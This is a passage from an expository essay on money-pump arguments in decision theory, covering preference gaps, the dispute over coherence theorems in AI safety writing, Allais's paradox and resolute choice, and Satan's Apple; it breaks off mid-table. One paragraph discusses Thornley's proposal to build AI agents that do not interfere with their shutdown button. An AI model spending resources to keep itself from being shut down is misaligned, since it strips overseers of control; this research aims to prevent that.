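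An agent may pick either option whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap in its preferences, so the distinction needs some other practical consequence. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference in a set of orderly preferences as a gap would not make the agent easier to exploit. The difference appears when one option becomes slightly worse or better. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, compares two pairs of options. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one if a bill is removed from the other. But someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when a dollar bill is added to the egg.

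Gustafsson's definition of a gap excludes cases where making one option even slightly worse would settle the comparison. He counts those as indifference. He also assumes that if an agent still cannot rank two options after some fee is added to one, the same is true for some fee added to the other. He admits that this assumption is substantial.

The test alone is not conclusive. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste gives the same pattern of answers about one, two and three lumps, but can rank every pair of options. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which conditions of rationality must hold for such answers to reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the answers may pose a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. This fits the coffee drinker, because a seller can exploit preferences that are complete but intransitive.

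### An apple, an orange and a small fee

Suppose an agent holds an apple and cannot rank it against an orange, and that fees of up to 20 cents on either fruit make no difference. A trader announces two offers:

1. Swap the apple for an orange.
2. If you did, swap the orange for the apple and pay 10 cents.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, an agent with an apple can swap it for an orange, then swap the orange for the apple less 10 cents. The agent does not prefer the apple to the orange, so it may accept the first swap. It also does not prefer the orange to the apple less 10 cents, so it may accept the second. It then has the apple it started with and 10 cents less.

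The agent's preferences don't require either swap, so the pump is permitting, not forcing. That makes it a poor scheme for the trader. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, it keeps the apple half the time, stops with the orange a quarter of the time and pays the fee a quarter of the time. The trader collects an average of 2.5 cents a round. In a quarter of the rounds, the trader exchanges an orange for an apple without receiving a fee, which they may not have wanted.

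### Gustafsson's case for caution

Gustafsson argues that the agent should refuse to give up the apple. He begins with an agent that makes both swaps. It has knowingly paid for what it could have kept, so its sequence of choices is irrational. An agent that is never irrational at any moment is not irrational over the whole period, so if this agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of its two choices must be irrational.

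The mistake must be the first swap, which is also the one the agent would regret. It cannot be the second, because by then the agent can no longer get the apple for free. It is choosing between an orange and an apple less 10 cents, and it prefers neither to the other. Gustafsson relies on separability for this step.

Finally, he extends this to agents that make the first swap and then keep the orange. Whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will actually do. So if the first swap is irrational when the agent goes on to pay, it is also irrational when the agent keeps the orange. The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of that option and something it does not prefer to the original.

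This protects the agent from the Single-Souring Money Pump. Gustafsson then builds a pump that works *because* the agent is cautious.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The trader announces four offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. An agent that refuses all four keeps the apple without paying anything.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends with |
|---|---|
| 1 | The apple less 10 cents |
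| 2 | The apple less 20 cents |
| 3 | An orange |
| 4 | An orange less 10 cents |

The agent works backwards from the last offer.

- **Offer 4:** The choice is between the apple and an orange less 10 cents. The agent cannot rank them, so it might do either.
- **Offer 3:** Refusing the orange could lead to an orange less 10 cents, which is worse, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to the orange. Precaution requires it to take the orange.
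- **Offer 2:** The agent now expects to get the orange if it refuses. It cannot rank the orange against the apple less 20 cents, so it might do either.
- **Offer 1:** Refusing could lead to the apple less 20 cents, which is worse than the apple less 10 cents, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to that. Precaution requires it to pay the 10 cents.

The agent therefore pays at once for an apple it already owned. Gustafsson says the trader could charge a large sum if there are enough rounds and the gap persists through small changes in wealth.

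Gustafsson shows that this pump does not depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake, even though refusing offer 2 is allowed and leads to another offer. The agent cannot reach offer 4 without a mistake, because if it reached offer 3 without one, it would still be reasoning well, and refusing offer 3 would be a mistake. If it could reach offers 2 and 3 without a mistake, it would expect to take the orange at offer 3, and precaution would make refusing offer 1 a mistake. If it could reach offer 2 but not offer 3 without a mistake, it would accept offer 2 and end with the apple less 20 cents, when it could have had the apple less 10. In every case it should have accepted offer 1.

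The argument needs everything the pump against circular preferences needed, except the assumption that a strict preference survives some small fee. It also needs the steps behind precaution and the assumption that a gap survives fees on both sides. If the gap survived fees on the apple but not on the orange, the agent would keep the apple at offer 4, because it would prefer the apple to an orange less 10 cents. Refusing every earlier offer could then lead only to the apple or the orange, so the agent would have no reason to pay.

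Gustafsson responds to the objection that completeness is too demanding because nobody has an opinion on every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them. An agent can have this disposition without having made the comparison, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing the answers.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

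Thornley proposes a rule that would protect an agent with gaps in its preferences: the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent that follows this rule and has swapped its apple for the orange will refuse the apple minus 10 cents, because it likes that less than the apple it gave up. It keeps the orange and pays nothing.

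The rule also changes the Precaution Money Pump. At offer 4, the agent has already turned down an orange, so it will not take an orange less 10 cents, and it keeps the apple. At offer 2, it has turned down the apple less 10 cents, so it will not take the apple less 20 cents. At offer 1, it has not yet turned anything down, so the rule does not apply. But refusing can now lead only to the apple or the orange. Neither is worse than the apple less 10 cents, and the apple is better, so the caution that made the agent pay now gives it a reason to refuse.

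Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its later choices. If the agent that gave up its apple had preferred the apple less 10 cents to the orange, the rule would have made it keep the orange, which it liked less. But it would then have preferred the full apple to the orange as well. Everything it could reach by giving up the apple would have been worse than the apple, so an agent that looked ahead would never have given it up.

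Gaps differ from circular preferences here because the agent with the apple avoids the loss without ever refusing something it prefers. The professorship candidate in the Upfront Money Pump, whose preferences are circular, could keep contract A for free only by refusing contract C when they preferred it.

Gustafsson had considered a similar approach, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this would block the Precaution Money Pump if it were a requirement of rationality, but he objects that it makes options matter after they are gone. Suppose the agent planned to keep the apple and has reached offer 4. It had a reason not to plan on an orange less 10 cents, since it could have had an orange for nothing. Once the free orange is no longer on offer, he sees nothing irrational in taking the orange less 10 cents. Taking it would make the earlier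 refusal look foolish, but a past mistake does not affect what is rational now.

The objection is a good one against anyone who says that the agent *must* follow the rule, but Thornley needs only a weaker claim. An agent that does follow the rule, and knows that it does, can swap its apple for the orange with no prospect of paying the fee. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break a tie, and replies that his case for precaution makes no assumption about what the agent believes. His case looks weakest here. If an agent was sure it would keep the orange and then paid to get the apple back, its prediction was false, and it is less clear that it *knowingly* paid for what it could have kept. The argument that the first swap is always irrational requires that the agent pay knowingly.

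### Petersen's formal result

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a general rule for choosing among plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent rules out plans that are unacceptable by its present preferences. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The agent uses these earlier comparisons only to choose among plans it now finds acceptable, so it never picks something it likes less than an available alternative.

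The agent can reach five results in the trader's series of four offers. Having the apple without paying is better than having it at either price, and having the orange without paying is better than having it and paying 10 cents. The agent may aim for the apple or the orange, and whichever it chooses, the tie-break stops it from later switching to one of the worse versions.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, even where its preferences permit but do not require it to. An agent that follows the rule is invulnerable when it knows what each choice will lead to. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty if it uses backward induction, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as in a sequential version of Newcomb's problem. The proof assumes that no circle of the agent's "at least as good as"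 judgements contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

Petersen counts a loss as forced if the agent's preferences alone compel it, while Gustafsson also counts losses compelled by those preferences combined with a duty to be cautious. An agent can therefore pass Petersen's test and fail Gustafsson's, so the formal result does not refute precaution. It does show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the losses that precaution was meant to prevent.

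### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley disputed a common claim in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who make this claim then argue that advanced AI agents would avoid dominated strategies and so would maximise expected utility.

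Thornley went through the theorems that these authors cite and found none that says this.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms, with no mention of losses |
| Dutch books | Limits on an agent's degrees of belief, but none on its preferences |
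| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under suitable beliefs, *given* complete and transitive preferences |

Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, but they rely on premises that an opponent can reject, such as separability. Gustafsson's full defence of expected utility theory also relies on completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options, in its arguments for the other axioms. Rejecting completeness does not affect his argument against circular preferences, because the Upfront Money Pump does not assume it.

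### Whether it pays to close the gaps

An agent might avoid paying a trader and still do worse than it could. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with gaps have an incentive to get rid of them. Their example is a shared pizza. Wentworth and Lorell accept a new topping only if both of them like it better than the one they have. They give the toppings these values:

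| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, Wentworth and Lorell prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose they will get 100 chances to make the first change and 200 to make the second, each on a separate evening. They could agree that Wentworth will never veto the first and that Lorell will veto only half of the second. They then eat as much anchovy as before, but 100 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. Each man loses 1 on the 100 evenings when he gives up his veto and gains 2 on the 100 evenings when the other does, so each gains 100 in total. The agreement gives the pair a complete ranking whenever neither may use his veto. They can keep revising it as long as a gap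 leaves room for a gain.

The two authors present this as an intuitive rather than rigorous argument. It assumes that the parties to the agreement share the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that they think about the future when they sign but not when they trade.

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that it covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. This veto can make an agent miss out on money even in the fruit case. Suppose the trader offers an orange for the apple and, if the agent accepts, then offers to trade back the apple plus 10 cents for the orange. An agent that accepts only what it strictly prefers refuses the orange, so it never gets the 10 cents. An agent that looks ahead can take the orange, then either keep it or trade it for the apple plus 10 cents. The first agent misses the gain because of the veto, so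 the example does not show that the gap in its preferences is at fault.

Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that once an agent following Petersen's rule has settled on a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The article had already compared such an agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that does not show that it preferred hay when it started. Petersen added in reply that an agent that picks an orange over an apple might pick the apple if it faced the same choice again, so picking the orange does not reveal a preference for it.

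Unexpected offers are harder to handle. Suppose the agent takes an orange over an apple, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers to swap the orange for the apple for a 10-cent fee. An extended version of the rule requires the agent to keep the orange, although it cannot rank the two options. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has a limit. If the agent's options fall into groups, with every option comparable to those in its own group and to none outside it, the agent can always choose freely among the best options from each group. It will refuse a worse apple after turning down a better one, but it can still choose either the best apple or the best orange.

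Wentworth and Petersen both care about this because Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to design AI agents that do not interfere with their own shutdown button. Wentworth wants the gaps to show in an agent's behavior, so that the agent never spends resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. Petersen agrees that letting an agent choose freely between plans does not guarantee this, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal. When they discussed it, Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave under the rule and those conditions together.

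## Allais's lotteries and the reply that one can stick to a plan

An agent can rank every pair of options without cycles and still pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they risk getting nothing either way and the first prize is bigger.

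Each preference seems sensible, and many people answer similar questions this way. But together the two preferences violate independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that deals with lotteries.

### What independence requires

Under independence, adding the same chance of the same third option to two options should not change how an agent compares them. For any options X, Y and Z, and any probability p above 0, the agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if it finds "X with probability p, otherwise Z" at least as good as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

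In the example, X is $1 million, Y is an even chance of $3 million, Z is nothing and p is two-thirds. A two-in-three chance of getting Y is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The second comparison therefore only adds a one-in-three chance of nothing to both options in the first, yet the preference reverses.

People may value a second and third million less than the first, which could explain either preference alone but not both. If winning nothing has a value of 0, $3 million a value of 1 and $1 million a value of v, the first preference requires v to be more than 1/2. The second requires 1/3 to be more than 2/3 × v, so v must be less than 1/2.

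The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's fifth postulate. It treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and points out that independence is the one that makes the value of a lottery proportional to the probabilities of its prizes.

### A die, a coin and a $100 fee

In the simplest way to exploit these preferences, the agent starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if a die shows one to four. A trader offers to swap it, for $100, for a ticket that pays $3 million if the die shows one to four and a coin then lands heads. The agent accepts because it prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If the die shows one to four, the trader offers $1 million for the new ticket before tossing the coin, and the agent accepts again. If the die shows five or six, both tickets are worthless. Either way, the agent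 ends up with what its first ticket would have paid, less $100.

*Money pumping*, another forum post, describes a scheme of this kind and calls it a "weak" money pump. The dean could start another round at once, but here the die has already landed, so the trader needs a new lottery for every $100. The post also concedes that an agent can protect itself by looking ahead. An agent that foresees selling the new ticket for $1 million has no reason to buy it.

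Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump works on an agent that does look ahead. The agent starts with the $3 million ticket, and the trader announces two offers:

1. Before the die lands, pay $100 and the trader will go away.
2. If the agent refused and the die shows one to four, swap the ticket for $1 million before the coin lands.

At the second offer, the agent would swap an even chance of $3 million for $1 million. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after a $100 fee, so it pays the $100 to keep that chance.

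| Result (each has a one-in-three chance) | Pay $100 | Refuse, then swap | Refuse both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die one to four, coin heads | $3,000,000 − $100 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Die one to four, coin tails | −$100 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Die five or six | −$100 | $0 | $0 |

The first column is $100 below the last in every row because the agent pays the fee for a ticket it already owned. Paying is therefore a sure loss compared with refusing everything. But in at least one row, paying is no worse than refusing and then swapping, which is why it looks attractive when the trader makes the first offer.

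An agent that did not look ahead would have refused to pay, intending to keep the ticket, but then swapped it. It would have ended with a lottery it originally liked less, but it would not have lost $100. The trader has no reason to worry about a refusal, since a ticket with an even chance of paying $3 million is worth $1.5 million on average and the trader would get it for $1 million.

The argument uses the same premises as the one against circular preferences, and does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive. It directly rules out only full reversals, where the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the lottery containing Y. An agent might instead prefer $1 million to the even chance of $3 million but be indifferent between the two longer shots. Gustafsson handles this case by reducing the $1 million to a slightly smaller amount that the agent still prefers to the even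 chance, say $999,900. A two-in-three chance of $999,900 is worse than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so the agent should now prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million. This is a full reversal, so the pump applies. The extra step requires transitivity, and the proof of the whole axiom also requires completeness.

### Allais's own lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of independence in 1953. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

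| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. But tickets 1–89 pay the same within each pair, and on the other 11 tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. So anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer L3 to L4 if their preferences satisfy independence.

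We cannot tell from these answers how someone would choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, the choice they would face if they learned that the ticket was one of the last 11. Gustafsson has a second pump that does not depend on how they would choose. With Allais's lotteries, it could work as follows. The agent will get L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. The trader first offers to go away for $100. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the coin to land and then offers a swap for $200, from L3 to L4 on heads or from L2 to L1 on tails.

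The agent would accept either swap, provided that a $200 fee doesn't change its preferences. Before the toss, its original position gives it a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The chances are the same after both possible swaps. The agent is therefore choosing between paying $100 and paying $200 for the same odds, so it pays $100 for odds it could have had for free. Even a very cautious agent should agree that the same odds are better at a lower price, so this step doesn't assume that caution is irrational.

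The same pump works against a pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. To win $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose a coin gives the agent the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. The agent's chance of winning is one half, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Swapping each bet for the one the agent prefers leaves that chance unchanged, so the agent again pays a small fee to avoid a larger one.

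### Hammond's theorem and three ways out

Long before these pumps, Hammond (1988) gave a related defence of independence in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, deriving it from principles about how an agent should move through a decision tree. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the theorem in simpler terms. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and it treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. At every point it also considers only what can still happen, which Hammond calls consequentialism. Then its later choices will always match the plan it preferred at the start if and only if its preferences satisfy independence.

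In the example with the die and the coin, the agent prefers, before the die lands, to plan on keeping the ticket. But if the roll is one to four, an agent that considers only what can still happen takes the $1 million, as it would if there had been no die.

Levi quotes Hammond's opening claim that almost no one questions the hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences. Hammond's theorem requires a stronger assumption, because someone could value acts only by their consequences and still think that the value of getting nothing depends on what else might have happened. Hammond returned to the argument in 2022 and based it on avoiding consequences that an agent could have predicted it would regret.

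An agent that violates independence has to give up one of the theorem's other principles, and Etchart-Vincent distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the agent gives up | What it does with the $3 million ticket |
|---|---|
| Always following the plan it liked best | Predicts that it would swap, and pays $100 to prevent it |
| Considering only what can still happen | Refuses both offers and keeps the ticket |
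| Multiplying out the stages | Refuses to pay, then swaps as it had planned |

Economists call the first agent sophisticated and the second resolute. The third agent values the ticket one stage at a time. It prefers $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, so it also prefers a two-in-three chance of getting $1 million to a two-in-three chance of getting that even chance, and does not want to prevent the swap. It would still prefer a *single* draw with a one-in-three chance of $3 million to one with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often fail to combine the stages of a lottery, but that this approach makes calculations in decision trees awkward, which may be why it has received little study.

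*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a sequel to the post that made the comparison with Euclid, likewise argues that rejecting independence does not in itself make an agent inconsistent. The theorem is compatible with this, since it shows only that such an agent must also reject something else.

### Risks that did not come about

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected Hammond's consequentialism. He argued that a risk someone has run can still matter to them after they have escaped it. The risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still affect what they prefer, just as a meal eaten an hour ago affects how much one wants another. On this view, an agent whose die has just shown one to four has already run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. It is therefore in a different position from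 someone who is offered $1 million or a coin toss without having run that risk, and it may prefer to keep the ticket.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses another of Machina's examples. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. No values for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can make a mixture of the two better than both. Suppose the coin favours Abbie. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would face her original choice again and would have to keep tossing the coin forever. Instead she gives Abbie the treat, because Ben has had his chance.

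The mother's behaviour is clearly reasonable, but it may not violate independence. She cares about fairness, so "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her". The lecture notes suggest a similar description of Allais's case, in which drawing ticket 100 after choosing L2 brings both no money and the frustration of having missed a near-certain million. If outcomes are described this way, the choices may fit expected utility theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* answers that someone could care only about money and still have Allais's preferences. Machina needs his claim about past risks to hold for such a person, and it is harder to accept there because fairness is not at stake.

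Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends the preferences themselves. Expected utility theory weights each possible gain by its probability. Buchak weights it by a function of the probability of doing at least that well, and allows the function to differ from person to person. On her view, giving extra importance to the worst outcome is rational but not required.

Suppose, for example, that an agent values every dollar equally and replaces each probability p with the weight p/(3 − 2p).

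| Lottery | Probability of winning | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Even chance of $3 million | 1/2 | 1/4 | $750,000 |
| One-in-three chance of $3 million | 1/3 | 1/7 | $428,571 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1 million | 2/3 | 2/5 | $400,000 |

This agent has both of the preferences from the start of the section. Its preferences are hard to call confused, because it follows an exact rule. But if the agent is sophisticated, the trader can charge it up to about $28,571, the difference between the last two values, to prevent a swap that the agent could have refused.

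### Sticking to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argued that the agent should refuse the swap. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questioned two unstated premises of exploitation arguments: separability and plan reduction, which is roughly the idea that a plan is worth as much as the lottery it amounts to. A resolute agent plans to refuse both offers, does so, and ends up with $100 more than the sophisticated agent in every row of the table.

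Gustafsson thinks this is plausible only until one asks how the agent manages to refuse $1 million. He finds six answers in the literature, of which four matter most here. A fifth, on which the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, reduces to the last of the four, because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. The sixth is the rule of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This rule helped the agent with the apple and the orange, but it doesn't help here, because at the second offer the agent prefers the million.

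#### Acting against a present preference

The agent might prefer the $1 million, all things considered, and keep the ticket anyway. Gustafsson calls this irrational. If the descriptions of the options already include everything the agent cares about, nothing else could justify choosing the one it likes less.

A planner can reply that keeping the ticket is part of a plan that is better than paying the $100. Gustafsson accepts that this was a good reason to make the plan, but denies that it is a reason to carry the plan out. At the second offer, the alternative to keeping the ticket is $1 million, and paying $100 to keep it is no longer an option.

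Many people who reject separability would accept his first point, that one should not act against one's all-things-considered preference, so it does not beg the question. His reply to the planner does, because it assumes that a reason no longer applies once the alternatives that gave rise to it are unavailable. This assumption is separability applied to reasons, which the planner has already rejected.

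#### Changing the preference

Adopting the plan might instead make the agent prefer the ticket to the million. Rabinowicz (1995) describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to fit a plan after choosing it. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to avoid a loss, the original ones still look defective. He adds that the ability to change one's preferences is an extra option, so it belongs in the decision tree, along with any disadvantages it has. If changing its preferences took effort that the agent would pay $150 to avoid, paying the trader $100 would be better.

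These objections work against an agent that changes its mind to escape the pump, and they do not presuppose separability. They fail against Machina's agent because its preferences always took past risks into account, so they do not change when the die lands. It never had a preference for the million that applied regardless of what had come before.

#### Losing the ability to deviate

On a third account, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson points out, however, that people who stick to their plans could usually have done otherwise. The account also changes the problem, because in the original the agent *can* accept the million.

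Etchart-Vincent has the same worry about commitment devices. One example in the article is a person who wants to drink a little and then stop, but cannot stop after starting. Throwing the bottles away may help, but it adds a new course of action. The trader's first offer in the pump is itself a commitment device, priced at $100. An agent with a free device would have no reason to buy the trader's, and this would not show whether its preferences were rational. Gustafsson's objection is fair, and a planner can accept it without giving up anything essential, because McClennen's claim was about what it is rational to do when one could still deviate.

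#### Caring about the plan for its own sake

The agent might care about doing what it planned. It might then prefer keeping the ticket and sticking to the plan to taking the million and abandoning the plan. Gustafsson replies that having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Any reasons the agent had for the plan no longer apply, so he considers it irrational to care about the plan for its own sake, as he does caring about having been pumped.

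This objection begs the question most clearly, because it assumes that the earlier situation is a sunk cost, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Gustafsson has a further argument, but it fits circular preferences better. A candidate who plans to keep contract A already prefers contract C when making the plan, and never has a reason other than the plan to take A over C at the last offer. By contrast, before the die lands, the agent prefers keeping the ticket later to swapping it, and the plan to refuse both offers gives the agent the best lottery available. Resolute choice is therefore easier to defend here than for circular preferences, where the plan serves only to avoid the fee.

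### Whether the agent values the money or the certainty

Critics of the money-pump argument for independence have defended the agent in two ways. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* attributes one defence to Teddy Seidenfeld, who thinks that the agent will pay but is not irrational, because the better course of action was never available to it. McClennen thinks that paying would be irrational but that the agent need not pay. The paper argues that the right defence depends on what the agent ultimately values.

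One answer is that the agent values only the money it ends up with. Losing $100 in every row of the table is then a clear failure. But the agent's preference for certainty is then only a guide to getting money, so at the second offer it can set that preference aside and keep the ticket without giving up anything it ultimately values.

The other answer is that the agent values certainty for its own sake, and so will take the million at the second offer. In that case, the $100 bought it the lottery it liked best among those it could actually get, and the critic has not shown that the agent served its aims badly. To prove that the preferences are irrational, the critic has to judge the loss by the first standard and predict the swap by the second.

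Gustafsson could answer, as he did for circular preferences, that he is criticising the preferences and not the payment. An agent whose preferences satisfied independence would keep its $100 when faced with the same two offers. But a resolute agent with Allais's preferences would keep it too. To rule that agent out, Gustafsson has to insist that the second choice depend only on what the agent can still reach.

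The pumps against independence therefore need separability to show that a preference is irrational. Someone who accepts separability should give up Allais's preferences, but someone who rejects it can keep them and never pay the trader. Updateless decision theory, for example, rejects it by judging whole policies from the start. Anyone who keeps the preferences this way must be willing to turn down $1 million for a coin toss that they would refuse if they had not planned on it.

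## Endless offers that cost even an agent with orderly preferences

Circular preferences, preference gaps and Allais's preferences each violate an axiom of expected utility theory. In money-pump arguments, the resulting losses are evidence that rationality requires the axiom. That inference is doubtful if an agent that satisfies every axiom can lose in the same way, and critics say it can when the offers never end. They conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much.

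### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She eats whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many slices she has to leave Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the slices at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and leaving Eden at −10. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, so Eve has answered all of them within two minutes.

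| Eve takes | Value of the apple | Cost of leaving Eden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first ten slices | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Every slice but the first | 0.5 | 10 | −9.5 |
| Every slice | 1 | 10 | −9 |

Eve can rank all the possible results, and her ranking contains no cycles. Taking the first slice makes her better off by 1/2, however many of the others she takes. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets an extra half apple with no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway, but she still gets the extra half apple. The same reasoning applies to every other slice, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0.

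Suppose first that Eve must choose all her slices at once. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that she then has no reason to take every slice. If she had finitely many plans, at least one would be best, and it would include every slice that would improve it. But she has infinitely many plans and none is best, because adding a slice improves any finite selection. She should just take a large finite number. An agent that follows updateless decision theory and chooses its policy at the start faces the same problem, so it needs some rule for settling on a policy that is good enough.

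When Eve decides slice by slice, what she should do depends on how her choices affect one another. If she can bind herself to a plan, making it impossible to depart from it, she can commit to ten slices and stay in Eden. If she thinks that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. But if she cannot bind herself and is sure that no choice she makes will influence a later one, she will be better off taking the next slice Satan offers, even if she had resolved to stop after a million. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every slice.

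To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding for her whether to take one slice. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so the best thing he can do for Eve is to take slice 37. The others reason the same way, so Eve loses Eden even though every advisor did the best he could for her.

The three authors conclude that rational people are punished in situations like this "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to them that the binding has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later slice, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

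This verdict depends on causal decision theory, which the three authors accept. If advisor 37 thinks the other advisors are like him, refusing his slice is evidence that they will refuse theirs, which an evidential decision theorist counts as a reason to refuse. In Meacham's example, the whole apple is worth only 1 and leaving Eden is a loss of 10, so an evidentialist Eve will refuse a slice if taking it would raise the probability that she takes infinitely many by more than ten percentage points. If she regards her choices as unrelated, however, she should take every slice under evidential decision theory too.

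### Paying Satan to leave

Taking every slice does not quite make Eve a money pump on Gustafsson's definition, because she gets to eat an apple, so her final position is not just her original one minus a fee. Satan can complete the pump by first offering to go away for a payment worth 1. Eve foresees that she will end up with −9 if he stays, so she pays and is left with −1. She could have kept 0 by refusing the fee and then every slice. She knew all the offers in advance, and she was as free to refuse them as the professorship candidate was to refuse the dean's. If Eve's preferences and choices are all rational, the Principle of Unexploitability is false as it stands.

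One could blame her inability to bind herself. Meacham turns this idea into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He thinks we should reject it because it resembles, and shares similar problems with, an earlier principle about mixed acts, in which an agent lets chance choose between its options. He also notes that the principle needs restricting, since it would otherwise excuse a theory on which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot.

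The principle could also excuse too many agents in other money pumps. The agent with Allais's preferences, for example, pays the trader only because it has no free way to bind itself. Anyone who excuses Eve because she cannot bind herself needs a reason not to excuse this agent.

The number of offers could be that reason. By Hammond's theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy independence and the theorem's other conditions never needs to pay for protection against itself in a finite series. The agent with Allais's preferences could therefore have avoided the loss by having more orderly preferences. Eve's preferences are already orderly, so she has no such remedy. A defender of money-pump arguments can restrict the Principle of Unexploitability to finite series and still keep the pumps against circular preferences, gaps and Allais's preferences, because those pumps are all finite.

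Arntzenius and colleagues likewise hold that Dutch-book arguments have no force when there are infinitely many bets. In one of their examples, which comes from McGee, a stranger will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. He offers an endless list of bets, beginning with these four:

| Bet | The buyer loses | The buyer wins | Expected value |
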